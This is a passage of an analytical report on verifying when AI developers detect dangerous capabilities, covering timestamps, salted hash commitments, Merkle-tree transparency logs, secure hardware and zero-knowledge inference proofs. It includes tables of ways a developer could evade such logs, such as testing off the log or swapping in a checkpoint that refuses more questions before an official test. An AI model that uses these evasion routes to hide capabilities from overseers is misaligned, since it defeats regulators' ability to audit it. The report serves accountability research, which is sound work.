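As Zinner describes it, the policy's plan for this threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop developing models. The plan includes ambitious security research, systematic alignment assessments, and the central, AI-searched records that are also a target in Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic also aims to make its own testing better at finding ways around its safeguards than all the participants in its established bug-bounty programs combined. Future Risk Reports should describe the progress and findings, subject to outside review. The policy recommends more demanding measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

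It is too early to call most of these duties missed. The target date for the central records is January 1, 2027, and the next Risk Report is due by mid-February. Anthropic wrote in the second amendment that it was still assessing the data and "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold, and that more reports would follow. That is a weak response to a condition the company had called imminent eight days earlier, though some of the planned work was already under way.

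The determination may not lead to a mandatory outside review either. That review requires, among other things, a model that has itself crossed the threshold. Because Anthropic based its determination on future models, it can maintain that no current model has crossed it.

For the same reason, the determination doesn't by itself start the 30-day period for publishing an analysis of an internal model. That period starts only if Anthropic judges a model in internal use to be significantly riskier than the models it has already analyzed publicly, which have included Mythos 5.2 since November 9. If Anthropic had made that judgment at the same time as its wider determination, the analysis would be due between December 2 and December 10, depending on the day it decided.

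## How a timestamp proves that a record existed

Anthropic has disclosed its automated-research determination but not the day it reached that conclusion. A company can prove that a record of such a determination existed by a certain time, without publishing the record, if an outside party signs and dates a short fingerprint of the file. The timestamp doesn't prove that the company knew nothing before then, which is what most disputes over detection dates are about.

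### Hashes and commitments

The fingerprint is a hash, a short string that a publicly known calculation produces from a file of any length. SHA-256, a common hash function, always produces 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one.

With a sound hash function, nobody can feasibly work back from the hash to the file, so a developer can publish the hash of a confidential report without revealing the report. Nobody can feasibly find two different files with the same hash either, so the developer can't substitute another report later. Publishing the hash therefore commits the developer to one file. When the developer releases that file, anyone can recompute its hash and check that it matches the published one.

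The guarantee against finding two files with the same hash matters because the developer chooses which file to hash. With a weak hash function, the developer could prepare two reports with the same hash, one concluding that the model met the threshold and one that it didn't. It could then timestamp that hash and later reveal whichever report suited it.

### A timestamp, step by step

A hash contains no date, but a service called a timestamping authority can add one by signing the hash together with the current time. Adams, Cain and colleagues (2001) set out the internet standard for this, RFC 3161, in *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)*. Suppose the hypothetical developer had used such a service for the results file that its overnight evaluation wrote on March 16.

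1. The developer's system calculates the hash of the file.
2. It sends the authority the hash and the name of the hash function, usually with a random number that it uses only once. The file itself stays with the developer.
3. The authority checks that the hash has the right length, and should refuse if it knows the hash function to be weak. It returns a token that contains the hash, the time and a unique serial number. The token also carries a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can make but anyone can check.
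4. The developer checks the signature and the hash, and makes sure that its random number has come back, which rules out an old reply. It stores the token with the file.
5. Months later, an auditor receives the file and the token, recomputes the hash and checks that it matches. The auditor also checks the signature and whether the authority has since revoked the certificate for its key.

If all this succeeds, the file existed by the stamped time, within the authority's stated margin of error. If anyone has changed even one digit of the score since then, the check fails.

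The token doesn't identify who requested it, so the developer should also sign the file or include its own name in it. The time is in UTC, the world standard, which avoids confusion between time zones. An evening decision in California on August 6 falls on August 7 in UTC, which might be why OpenAI's two posts about Astra differ by a day.

### What the stamp leaves open

If the March 16 token becomes known, it would be hard for the developer to claim that its first evidence came in April. The token wouldn't show that the score is right, because the authority never sees the file and would also stamp an invented result. It also wouldn't rule out an earlier test on March 9 that had the same result but that the developer never stamped.

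A developer can also stamp contradictory records and later reveal only the more convenient one. On April 13, for example, it could stamp one memo concluding that the model met the threshold and another concluding that it didn't. Both tokens would be genuine, so catching this requires a shared public list of records, such as a transparency log.

Dating a detection is harder still. Suppose the researcher who opened the file wrote a note about it and had it stamped on March 23. The token proves that the researcher knew by March 23, but they might have read the file on March 20 and written the note later. In that case, the safeguards were late. The stamp gives only the latest possible date of detection, so it can't rule out the earlier date that a critic usually suspects.

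Timestamps work much better when a company needs to show that something already existed. A nearly final draft of Anthropic's February 2026 policy, timestamped before the first signs of Mythos Preview's ability, would be strong evidence against the suspicion that the company rewrote its rules for that model.

### Why a short verdict needs a salt

Suppose a developer publishes the hash of a one-line verdict, "threshold met". An outsider can't reverse the hash but can hash both "threshold met" and "threshold not met" and see which one matches. Adding a date and a model name to the line barely helps. With 365 dates, 20 possible names and two verdicts, there are only 14,600 possible lines, and an ordinary laptop can hash them all in under a second.

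The remedy is a salt, a long random string that the developer adds to the record before hashing it and keeps secret until opening the commitment. The committed line might be "threshold met", the date and 32 random characters. If those characters hold 128 bits of randomness, there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible salts for each verdict. Trying them all at a trillion guesses per second would take about ten billion billion years.

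A salt also hides repetition. As Adams and colleagues point out, two tokens for the same data contain the same hash, so an observer can infer that the data is the same. If the developer published an unsalted hash of "threshold not met" every Monday, the hash would stay the same until the week the verdict changed, and outsiders would notice the change without having to guess the hashed text. Using a fresh salt each week prevents this. The developer has to keep every salt, because it can't open a commitment without the matching one, and an outsider couldn't easily tell whether the developer had lost the salt or was refusing to reveal it.

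### Stolen, retired and aging keys

Someone who steals the authority's signing key can make a token today that is dated last March. Under RFC 3161, nobody should trust any token signed with that key after the theft is known, including the genuine ones. The authority may be able to identify the false tokens if it kept a full record of those it issued. A developer is safer if it also has a token from a second authority.

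An authority may also retire a key that nobody has stolen. Tokens from before the retirement remain valid if the authority records why it revoked the certificate. If it records no reason, verifiers have to treat every token signed with that key as invalid.

Even a well-guarded key becomes easier to break as computers and methods of attack improve. The standard recommends stamping old tokens again, which shows that they existed while they were still hard to forge. If the hash function is the weak part, the new stamp must also cover the original file, using a stronger hash. The 2001 text gives MD5 and SHA-1 as examples of hash functions, and researchers have since produced pairs of different files that share a hash under each function. Anthropic has reported a further attack on SHA-1, according to The Next Web's *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms*.

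Re-stamping became more urgent in December 2026. On December 2, US agencies warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in current use, according to Matishak and Martin's *Feds* (2026). The National Security Agency did not specify which systems (Paoletto, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, 2026). Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) issued a joint statement describing weaknesses in the underlying mathematics that do not affect the newer post-quantum standards and pose no immediate threat to the public.

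Many timestamping authorities still sign with older methods, so some of their tokens might stop being reliable proof early. The developers whose dates are in dispute could be among the first able to forge a stamp. There is no sign that any of them has done so, but the risk is a good reason to protect important records now, either with a post-quantum signature or with a method that doesn't depend on a signature.

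### Linked, blockchain and qualified timestamps

Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta, then at Bell Communications Research, proposed linked timestamps in 1991 so that users would not have to trust the timestamping service completely. Each token includes a hash of the one before it, forming a chain, and the service regularly publishes the latest link somewhere that is hard to alter. Surety, which sold such a service, used the classified section of *The New York Times*. To insert a backdated record, the service would have to change every later link and every printed copy of the newspaper. But a dishonest service could still falsify times between publications, so a weekly notice alone fixes a date only to within a week.

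OpenTimestamps, a free system, uses the Bitcoin blockchain in place of the newspaper. A server hashes the submitted fingerprints in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one hash is left, which it puts in a Bitcoin transaction. Each user keeps the intermediate hashes that connect their file to the published hash, which for a million files is 20 hashes each. Backdating a record would mean redoing the enormous computation behind every block added since. Bitcoin's clock can be off by a couple of hours, but that hardly matters for a 30-day deadline.

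The European Union's eIDAS regulation adds legal weight to existing timestamping techniques. A provider under official supervision can issue a qualified timestamp, and courts in every member state must presume that its date is accurate and that the file is intact. Whoever disputes the date has to prove it wrong. The presumption doesn't cover whether the file's contents are true. An ordinary timestamp doesn't get this presumption, though a court can't reject it merely because it is electronic or unqualified.

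| Method | What a verifier has to trust | If someone steals the signing key |
|---|---|---|
| RFC 3161 token | One authority's honesty, clock and security | All tokens signed with the key become doubtful |
| Linked timestamp | The hash function, and outsiders' copies of the published links | The thief still can't insert a record behind a published link |
| OpenTimestamps | The hash function, and that nobody can rewrite Bitcoin's history | The proof doesn't depend on a signing key |
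| Qualified EU timestamp | One authority under official supervision | Same technical problem; a challenger can use the theft to rebut the presumption |

An RFC 3161 token combined with a blockchain record would probably be enough evidence in a dispute between a developer and its critics. The token gives a precise time, and the blockchain gives a rougher one that can still be relied on if the authority that issued the token fails.

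### Proving that a record is no older than it looks

All these methods establish the latest date on which a record could have been created. To establish the earliest date, the developer can include something in the record that nobody could have known before then, much as a hostage photograph includes that day's newspaper. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology runs a public beacon for such purposes that publishes a new random value every minute.

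Suppose the developer's software includes the beacon's value from 2 a.m. on March 16 in the results file, and gets the file stamped at 9 a.m. The file must have been completed between those times, but the results in it could be older, because anyone can paste a new number into an old report. The random value therefore has to affect the test itself. It could select 40 tasks from a pool of 400 and determine the random choices the model makes as it writes its answers. Results from February would then almost certainly not match the tasks and answers that the value produces. An auditor could check this by rerunning a few tasks, as long as the developer's system can reproduce its outputs exactly.

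A developer can also prove the order of two records by including the first record's timestamp token in the second. Timestamps alone don't prove the order, because the record with the later timestamp may be the older one. Neither timestamps nor linked records rule out an earlier test that the developer left out.

### Anthropic's commitments to undisclosed flaws

Anthropic already uses hash commitments on a large scale for flaws in other people's software. When it announced Mythos Preview on April 7, over 99 percent of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched, and describing them would have helped attackers. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) instead gives SHA-3 hashes of reports on some of them, including attacks on web browsers and a smartphone's lock screen, and a flaw in software that runs virtual machines. A footnote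 acknowledges that the hashes prove nothing about what is in the files, which "could be empty".

They promised to replace each hash with the underlying document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the affected party, so the deadline for a flaw reported on April 7 was August 20. As with the 30-day clause, the company largely controls when this period starts.

The April hashes are dated by the publication of the post, so the evidence for their date depends on outsiders who saved a copy. News coverage may not help. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* mentions the commitments but doesn't reprint any hashes, so it can't be used to check whether the list has changed.

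In May, Anthropic launched a public dashboard with a ledger of commitments that held 7,349 entries by November 2. Each entry is the hash of a structured record that includes the affected project, a description of the flaw, steps to reproduce it, the time of discovery and the severity ratings at that point. Once Anthropic reveals a finding, anyone can download the record and check it against the hash. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) specifies the order of the fields and forbids stray spaces, because a different order or an extra space would change the hash.

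If the security firm that reviewed a flaw later revises its severity rating, the dashboard shows the new rating beside the original. The same approach would suit capability tests whose scores change on review. The listed fields include no random salt, but the descriptions and reproduction steps are presumably too detailed to guess. A one-line verdict in the same format would need a salt because it would be easier to guess.

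The ledger's dates are weaker evidence than its hashes. In May, Anthropic described the ledger as a way to prove that a finding existed and when it was committed. But in the November version, Anthropic (2026) explains that the dates in the "Date committed" column come from its own records and can be earlier than the day it calculated the hash or first listed it. If a copy saved on November 2 contains an entry dated October 31, the copy proves only that the hash existed by November 2.

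Outside copies can be informal. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a message sent to a public security mailing list on May 23, quotes the dashboard's count of 1,596 disclosed flaws. Anthropic couldn't easily change that figure now without somebody noticing, although the message doesn't date any individual hash.

In June, Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck compared the ledger with other public records in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*. He found that Anthropic had not yet revealed ten findings that were past its 90-day limit. In several other cases, a patch seemed to have come out before Anthropic reported the flaw, perhaps because someone else had found it first. The ledger also lacked a FreeBSD flaw, which Garrity could notice only because Anthropic had publicized the flaw in April. The flaw was on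 the dashboard by November.

### Commitments to threshold evaluations

The ledger covers software flaws, not tests of whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. No published hash supports Anthropic's November determination or any date in the Mythos Preview and Astra timelines.

The technical obstacles seem small, since Anthropic already maintains thousands of commitments. A salted hash would reveal nothing about a dangerous test. Competitors might infer from a sudden burst of new hashes that something had happened, but a developer could avoid this by publishing one combined hash every week, whether or not it had run any tests.

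A bigger problem is that companies may have little incentive to timestamp their discoveries. In their December statement, Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that they had "promptly" reported the cryptographic weaknesses to the government but would not publish "exact discovery timelines". The statement contains no hash commitment to those timelines. Even if each company had stamped a record when it found a weakness, the stamp could not have proved that its report was prompt, because readers could not rule out a much earlier discovery. The stamp could only have proved a minimum delay between discovery and report, which is more useful to a critic than to the company.

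A developer therefore has good reason to timestamp a policy draft or a finished safeguard, but little reason to timestamp the first worrying score. Evaluation software that automatically timestamped every results file would remove that choice, at least for tests run with it.

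## How transparency logs expose altered or missing records

A transparency log is a public list of records that its operator can add to but can't alter or shorten without outsiders being able to detect it. If a developer had to log the result of every scheduled capability test, it could not drop its first worrying score unnoticed, and a skipped test would leave a visible gap. But a log can't reveal a test that somebody ran without recording it. To rule out an earlier detection, an investigator would also need records of the developer's computer activity, or an inspection.

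### An eight-entry log

Suppose the hypothetical developer logs a test plan on Monday, February 2, then one record every Monday through March 23. The log then has eight entries, and entry 7 records the worrying result of March 16.

The developer arranges the entries in a Merkle tree, which uses the same pairwise hashing as OpenTimestamps. It hashes each entry to get h1 through h8, then hashes those in pairs, so h1 and h2 give h12. Two more rounds leave a single hash, the root, which would change if anyone altered an entry.

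```
                    root
              /              \
         h1234                h5678
        /     \              /     \
      h12     h34          h56     h78
     /  \    /  \         /  \    /  \
    h1  h2  h3  h4       h5  h6  h7  h8
```

The developer then publishes a signed tree head, which contains the number of entries, the root, the time and the developer's digital signature. The tree head commits the developer to the full contents of the log.

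An inclusion proof shows that a particular record is in the log. For the March 16 result, the developer gives an auditor entry 7 and the hashes h8, h56 and h1234. The auditor hashes the entry to get h7, combines h7 with h8 to get h78, combines h78 with h56 to get h5678, and combines h5678 with h1234. If the final hash matches the root in the signed tree head, the entry is in the log. The auditor learns nothing about the other seven entries, provided each contains a secret salt.

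Doubling the length of a log adds only one hash to each proof. A million is just under 2²⁰, so a proof for a log of a million entries takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes if each hash is 32 bytes.

A consistency proof shows that a newer log contains everything in an older one, unchanged and in the same order. On March 9 the log had six entries, and its root was the hash of h1234 and h56. An auditor who saved that root can check the March 23 log with h1234, h56 and h78. Hashing h1234 with h56 must give the old root. Hashing h56 with h78 gives h5678, and hashing h1234 with h5678 must give the new root. If the developer had rewritten entry 3 in the meantime, no value of h1234 would pass both checks.

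*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (RFC 9162), an internet specification by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, sets out the rules these proofs follow. A consistency proof for a log of a million entries never takes more than 21 hashes. The rules add one prefix when hashing an entry and another when hashing a pair of hashes, so nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as a record.

### Certificate Transparency

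The best-tested transparency logs protect websites. When a browser connects to a bank's site, it relies on a certificate from a company, called a certificate authority, confirming that the site belongs to the bank. In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued hundreds of false certificates. One was for Google's sites, and somebody used it to spy on people in Iran. DigiNotar detected the intrusion in July, but the public learned of it only in late August, after a Gmail user in Iran reported a browser warning.

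Certificate Transparency makes false certificates much harder to hide. Laurie (2013) set out the original version, RFC 6962, in *Certificate Transparency*. Authorities submit their certificates to public logs, which anyone can check for certificates that shouldn't exist. The logs don't prevent false certificates, but with them Google could have noticed one for its own sites without waiting for DigiNotar to disclose it.

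A log answers each submission with a signed receipt promising to add the certificate within a set time, called the maximum merge delay, which is usually 24 hours. If the log later can't prove that it did so, the receipt is evidence against it. *Maximum Merge Delay*, a discussion among people who run and check these logs, found that the standard was not entirely consistent about what has to happen within that time. An operator might only have to sign a tree head that covers the certificate, or it might also have to publish that tree head.

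A dishonest operator could also keep two versions of a log, showing the victim's browser the one that includes the false certificate and everyone else the one without it. Each version would pass its own consistency checks, so neither audience would notice unless they compared tree heads. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and leave the solution to others.

The usual solution is to have independent organizations, called witnesses, sign the tree heads too. Each witness remembers the last tree head it signed and signs a new one only after checking a consistency proof between the two. Users then accept a tree head only if enough witnesses have signed it. *tlog cosignature*, a technical specification for these signatures, calls this rule a quorum.

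Suppose there are five witnesses and users require four signatures. Two conflicting versions would need eight signatures, so at least three witnesses would have to sign both. If users required only three signatures, one dishonest witness could be enough. The protection fails altogether if the regulator and the public rely on separate groups of witnesses. Witnesses also don't judge what the entries say, as Transparency.dev's *Can I get a witness network* points out, so somebody else has to read them.

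Other fields have adopted the same structure. Sigstore, a free service for signing software, records signatures in a public log so that developers can notice releases they didn't make. The Go programming language has a similar log for shared code. *Right to History* (2026) proposes one for the actions of AI agents and reports that an earlier design needed only 3 KB of proof for a log of 80 million events.

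### How real logs have failed

On June 30, 2021, a monitoring program run by Andrew Ayer raised an alert about the certificate log Yeti 2022. The program had downloaded the log's first 65,569,149 certificates, and their root hash didn't match the one the operator had signed. Ayer traced the fault to entry 65,562,066, where a single bit had flipped, probably because of a hardware error or a cosmic ray, before the operator signed the tree head.

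The operator couldn't repair the log because it had already committed to the wrong hash, and finding a certificate that matched that hash was computationally infeasible. The operator made the log read-only, and browsers prepared to stop relying on it. *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (Ayer, 2021) explains that web users noticed nothing because browsers require receipts from several logs. The episode is reassuring about detection, since an outsider found one wrong bit among 65 million certificates, but it also shows that a single honest mistake can force a log out of service.

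Mistakes in running transparency logs are fairly common. Ayer, in *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, counts 23 failures from 2016 to 2025, 16 of them fatal to the log. In six cases, a log issued a receipt and then never added the certificate. Five logs missed the deadline for adding entries, five were down for days, and four published conflicting tree heads. Ayer attributes most of the failures to poor storage design or to software that issued receipts before it finished adding entries. One involved a security breach, but Ayer attributes none to an operator trying to rewrite the log's history.

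In 2025, some logs run by DigiCert, a large certificate authority, grew so fast that they stopped performing properly. Blevins (2025), in *DigiCert working to address log issues*, explained that these logs did not limit how quickly people could submit certificates, and promised to add a limit.

Failures in private audit records can be harder to notice. On April 1 and 2, 2026, a certificate authority called Certainly issued 5,868 certificates whose internal audit entries were partly or entirely missing. All but one came from a load test that had overwhelmed the logging software. The company found the gap only during its annual audit, after all the certificates had expired. Google Trust Services' *Missing authorization audit log entry for certificate issuance* (2025) reports that an automated check found a single missing event. Both authorities could compare the audit log with a second record,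 the certificates themselves, and a log of capability tests needs a similar record to check it against.

### A log for capability tests

Certificate authorities mostly submit their certificates to logs that other organizations run, but an AI developer would probably both write the entries and run the log. Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, describes newer logs that work this way. Their users check inclusion proofs directly instead of relying on receipts, and the logs have stronger protection against an operator showing different versions to different users.

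The hypothetical developer's log could work as follows:

1. Before the tests begin, the developer logs a sealed test plan. The plan sets the tests, the number of tasks, the prompts and tools, the scoring rules and the score that triggers a review. The dates on which entries are due are public.
2. Each Monday, the testing software runs the test on the latest checkpoint. It logs a numbered, salted hash of the full result, including negative results, together with the hash of the checkpoint.
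3. If there is no test, the developer still logs an entry with the reason. Every entry looks the same from outside.
4. The developer keeps the tested checkpoints, the test materials and the raw output.
5. Independent witnesses sign every new tree head.
6. A regulator can later require the developer to open any entry.

The public would see eight hashes and eight dates. A regulator who opened all the entries on April 1 might find this:

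| Entry | Date | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | February 2 | Plan: 40 tasks every Monday; review any score of 20 or more |
| 2 | February 9 | No checkpoint yet |
| 3 | February 16 | 10 of 40 |
| 4 | February 23 | 13 of 40 |
| 5 | March 2 | No test; computing cluster down for maintenance |
| 6 | March 9 | 17 of 40 |
| 7 | March 16 | 27 of 40 |
| 8 | March 23 | 28 of 40, with a researcher's note on the March 16 score |

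The March 2 gap matters because the model acquired the ability that day. If the developer kept the checkpoint from March 2, the regulator could test it now. The log would also help show when the rules changed. If the developer had raised the review score from 20 to 30 on March 17, the amended plan would have its own entry right after the result of 27.

A small change to the testing software would make the log much more useful for dating a detection. Ayer recommends that logs issue no receipt until they have signed and stored a tree head that covers the entry. The testing software could likewise withhold each score until then. Staff could not learn the March 16 result from the official test before the tree head existed, so the tree head's time would be the earliest possible detection date for that result. An ordinary timestamp gives only the latest possible date. If the software also logged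 when someone first opened the result, the detection date would no longer depend on the researcher's memory.

*The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026), a proposal for recording the policy decisions of AI systems, also focuses on when software may confirm that it has saved a record. Its design produces local evidence without the public checks of a transparency log, so it would be more useful to a company that wants good records than to an outsider who distrusts them.

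Parts of the scheme could start as ordinary reporting. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for describing AI tests, asks whether the developer tested earlier versions of a model and left out the results. It also requests a timeline from running a test to releasing its results, including who received them at each stage, and suggests publishing hashes of private test plans. A developer could still answer falsely, but giving a specific false answer is riskier than not answering.

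### Ways to cheat the log

| Attempt | Does the log reveal it? | What else an investigator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Changing or deleting an old entry | Yes | An earlier tree head |
| Showing the regulator a different log | Yes, if the regulator and the public rely on the same witnesses | The witnesses' signatures |
| Skipping a test and logging nothing | Yes | Only the public schedule |
| Skipping a test and inventing a reason | No | Computer records, or a test of the kept checkpoint |
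| Logging a vague result | Only once someone opens the entry | A fixed format and the raw output |
| Opening only the favorable entries | Yes | The power to open the rest |
| Logging an invented score | No | A repeat of the test, or proof of how it ran |
| Testing off the log | No | Records of every computing job, or an inspection |

A developer could log "elevated performance, further work needed" instead of recording that the model solved 27 of 40 tasks, and later argue that nobody had realized the result was above the trigger. The plan should therefore require fixed fields, including the number of tasks solved and a hash of the raw output. Software can prevent an entry from being closed with an empty field, but the public can't check that the fields are filled in while the entry is sealed.

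A transparency log makes selective disclosure easier to notice. If the developer published entries 3, 4 and 6 to show that its model was safe, readers would see that five other entries remained sealed. Some of those might be harmless, and the developer might have good reasons not to publish the plan. A regulator could resolve the doubt by opening all the sealed entries. Similarly, if a developer logged two contradictory memos and published only one, readers could see that another entry existed because both would have numbers.

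The most serious weakness is that tests can be run without being logged. Suppose a researcher runs the test privately on Friday, March 13, and sees a score of 26. The company then has three days before Monday's official test, and it could submit a checkpoint that refuses more questions. The log would look complete, but the detection date would be at least three days late.

The Friday test would be too small to show up in total computing use. If it ran on 8 chips for 10 hours, it would use 80 chip-hours, compared with 72 million for a training run on 50,000 chips for 60 days. An investigator would need a list of individual jobs to compare with the log, much as an auditor can compare certificates with audit entries. That list could be false, but *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2026) suggests a way to check it. A verifier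 reruns some of the inputs on its own machines with the software the company claims to be using. The results can differ slightly because chips round numbers differently, but the paper shows how to predict and reproduce that rounding exactly. If a logged job doesn't produce its recorded output, the verifier knows something is wrong.

Even a complete job list would miss a researcher who asks the model dangerous questions through the company's internal chat tool. That looks like ordinary use, and only the chat records or the people involved could reveal it. Logging every prompt would catch some of these cases but would considerably reduce staff privacy.

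### Proving that the logged score is real

A regulator can check a score by repeating the test on the saved checkpoint, but that requires access to a very valuable model. Researchers are working on ways to show that a particular model produced a particular result without revealing the model.

Secure hardware runs a program in an isolated, encrypted part of a chip that even the machine's owner can't read or alter. The chip then signs an attestation, a statement that includes hashes of the code it loaded. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), the attestation can also include a fresh value chosen by the verifier, so nobody can reuse an old attestation.

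*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a system close to the scheme above. The developer loads an encrypted model into the secure hardware, and an auditor loads encrypted test code and questions, so neither sees the other's secrets. The hardware runs the test and publishes a signed result in a transparency log, together with hashes of the model, the code and the questions. The prototype ran three benchmarks of 500 prompts each on a small Llama model.

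The secure version was slow because its hardware had no graphics chips (GPUs). It produced 1.84 tokens (fragments of text) per second, compared with 202 on an ordinary GPU. The reported prices per 100,000 tokens, $5.80 for the secure version and $0.12 for the GPU, imply that the secure version cost about 48 times as much. The paper's summary puts the cost at 21.7 times as much, but that figure compares an ordinary processor with a GPU.

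Newer hardware has removed most of this slowdown. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) measured a 4 to 8 percent loss of speed on Nvidia's H100 GPUs. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) found a loss of about 1 to 3 percent on the newer B200, but 30 to 40 percent with standard software settings. Both work at Confidential.ai, a company with an interest in low figures, though they compared secure and ordinary runs on the same machine. With losses of a few percent, a developer could run every threshold test on secure hardware. The verifier would still have to trust the chip maker, and researchers keep finding attacks on such chips.

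Zero-knowledge proofs remove the need for that trust by letting a company prove mathematically that a committed model produced an answer, while keeping the model's weights secret. These proofs now require much less computation than they used to. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that took about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve and suggested that such proofs could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development.

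Anthropic tested FlashProve on a Llama model with 400 billion parameters. The proof for one request was about 19 MB and took about 17 seconds to check on an ordinary processor, according to the Chinese news report *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (智东西, 2026). An earlier system needed a 93.6 GB proof and 17.7 hours of checking for the same model, though the hardware and the task were different. Making a FlashProve proof takes 70 to 95 times as much computing as generating the answer, according to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026).

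Proving the computation behind every customer request would be far too expensive, but capability tests use a tiny share of a developer's computing. If a 40-task test cost $1,000 to run, proving all of it would cost $70,000 to $95,000, and proving a sample would cost less. To bring the March 16 score below the trigger, the developer would have to replace at least eight correct answers with wrong ones. If it committed to all 40 answers and a verifier then chose 10 at random for proof, the chance that the sample included none of the eight false answers would be less than 8 percent.

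The length of the tests is a harder problem. *Sable* (2026), a paper on a rival system, gives FlashProve's context as 1,024 tokens, less than two pages of text. Tests in which an AI agent works for hours involve far more. *zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) reports proving a whole coding-assistant run in 99.7 seconds, but *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), a survey of such systems, lists zkAgent's model as GPT-2, which dates from 2019.

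FlashProve also proves a simplified, whole-number version of the calculation, which can differ from what the real model does. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) tries to fix this by checking samples of the real calculation. By default, it accepts an answer even if almost half of the computation was wrong. This is good enough to catch a provider that secretly uses a cheaper model, but a regulator would want stricter settings, which require more computation.

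*zkLLMPoT* (2026) is closer to what a regulator needs, because it proves that a committed model reaches a claimed score on inputs the auditor chooses. According to Xia and colleagues, proving one 512-token check takes 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model, and verifying the proof takes less than half a second. The proving time is the sum of separate measurements of the model's components, so a complete run could take longer.

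| Method | Measured cost | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Secure H100 (*Confidential LLM Inference*) | 4–8% slower | Trust in the chip maker |
| Secure B200 (Asad and Grunseid) | 1–3% slower; 30–40% with standard settings | Trust in the chip maker |
| FlashProve (Pogorelec) | 70–95 times the computing | Short texts; simplified calculation |
| *zkLLMPoT* | 131 seconds for a 512-token check of a 13-billion-parameter model | Estimated from separate components |

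*Beyond Training*, a feasibility review from September 2026, concluded that zero-knowledge proofs still needed research and development before anyone could use them with frontier models. FlashProve has since weakened that conclusion for short answers. The conclusion still holds for long agent tests, so secure hardware is the better choice for now.

Neither method shows that a test was good. A developer could prove that a checkpoint scored 10 out of 40 when the prompt was poor. The registered plan helps because it commits the developer to a prompt in advance, and an expert can later judge whether that prompt was a serious attempt.

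### Secrecy, security and burden

Competitors would learn very little from identical weekly entries, but they could learn more if the developer opened entries early or added extra ones after a surprising score. The developer should therefore hold extra notes until the next regular entry.

The security objection is stronger, because someone could steal any checkpoint the developer keeps as evidence. The developer could store old checkpoints offline, encrypt them and split the key between itself and a regulator. For an exceptionally dangerous model, the regulator might reasonably allow deletion after a supervised test, with both the test result and the deletion recorded in the log.

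The log costs almost nothing to run, at 52 entries a year. Storing the checkpoints costs more, but not much for a frontier developer. A checkpoint with a trillion parameters takes up about 2 TB at two bytes per parameter, so a year of weekly copies would need about 104 TB. At a typical cloud price of around $20 per terabyte a month, that comes to roughly $2,000 a month. The main burden is weekly testing, though light automated tests would be enough for most entries.

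Developers may also fear that critics will treat every missing entry as a cover-up. This concern is reasonable, because most failures in certificate logs were engineering mistakes. A sensible rule would give developers a few days to explain a gap and penalize them only for gaps that recur or that they can't explain. The explanation should be logged as its own entry so that no one can change it later.

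No one can yet make AI developers keep such a log. Certificate logs work because browsers reject certificates without enough valid receipts. *Certificate Authorities Are Once Again Issuing Certificates That Don't Work* (Ayer, 2025) reports that 16 authorities mishandled a change of logs within about a week, and some or all major browsers refused the resulting certificates. Customers soon complain to an authority that makes this mistake. An AI developer that logs nothing can still release its model, unless a regulator, an insurer or a large customer requires a complete log.

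## What outside evaluators, auditors and employees can confirm

Nobody yet requires AI developers to keep a transparency log, so anyone checking a detection date has to rely on people who had access to the company. An outside tester can usually confirm only that a model had a capability by the time of the test. Employees, and evaluators who work inside the company, may know the detection date, but their agreements often limit what they can say.

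Suppose the hypothetical developer gave outside testers its model for ten business days, from Monday, April 27 to Friday, May 8, and released it on May 11.

| Who | What they could see | What they could confirm | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-release tester | The nearly finished model | The capability existed by April 27 at the earliest | Staff had detected it five weeks before |
| Embedded evaluator | The results file, the access log, perhaps staff messages | The test on March 16 and the detection on March 23 | The developer's control over access and publication |
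| Compliance auditor | Procedures and committee minutes | The determination on April 13 | Nothing required a record of the detection |
| Government institute | Its own tests and any private notice | The day it got the model or the notice | Official secrecy |
| The researcher who opened the file | The score | The detection itself | Confidentiality, and fear of losing the job |

### Testing shortly before release

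Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Tests done that late cannot show what staff saw in earlier checkpoints.

METR's work on Claude Opus 5.5 was fairly typical. Anthropic let METR send the model tasks through an online interface for ten business days. METR (2026) wrote that it did not intend this work to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies, so METR's name in a system card doesn't mean METR checked the 30-day clause.

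For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) also received scores on 212 benchmarks and answers to a questionnaire, and interviewed an Anthropic employee. A tester could use such a questionnaire to ask when anyone at the company first saw a score above a given level. The company might answer falsely, but the tester would have a written record of its answer.

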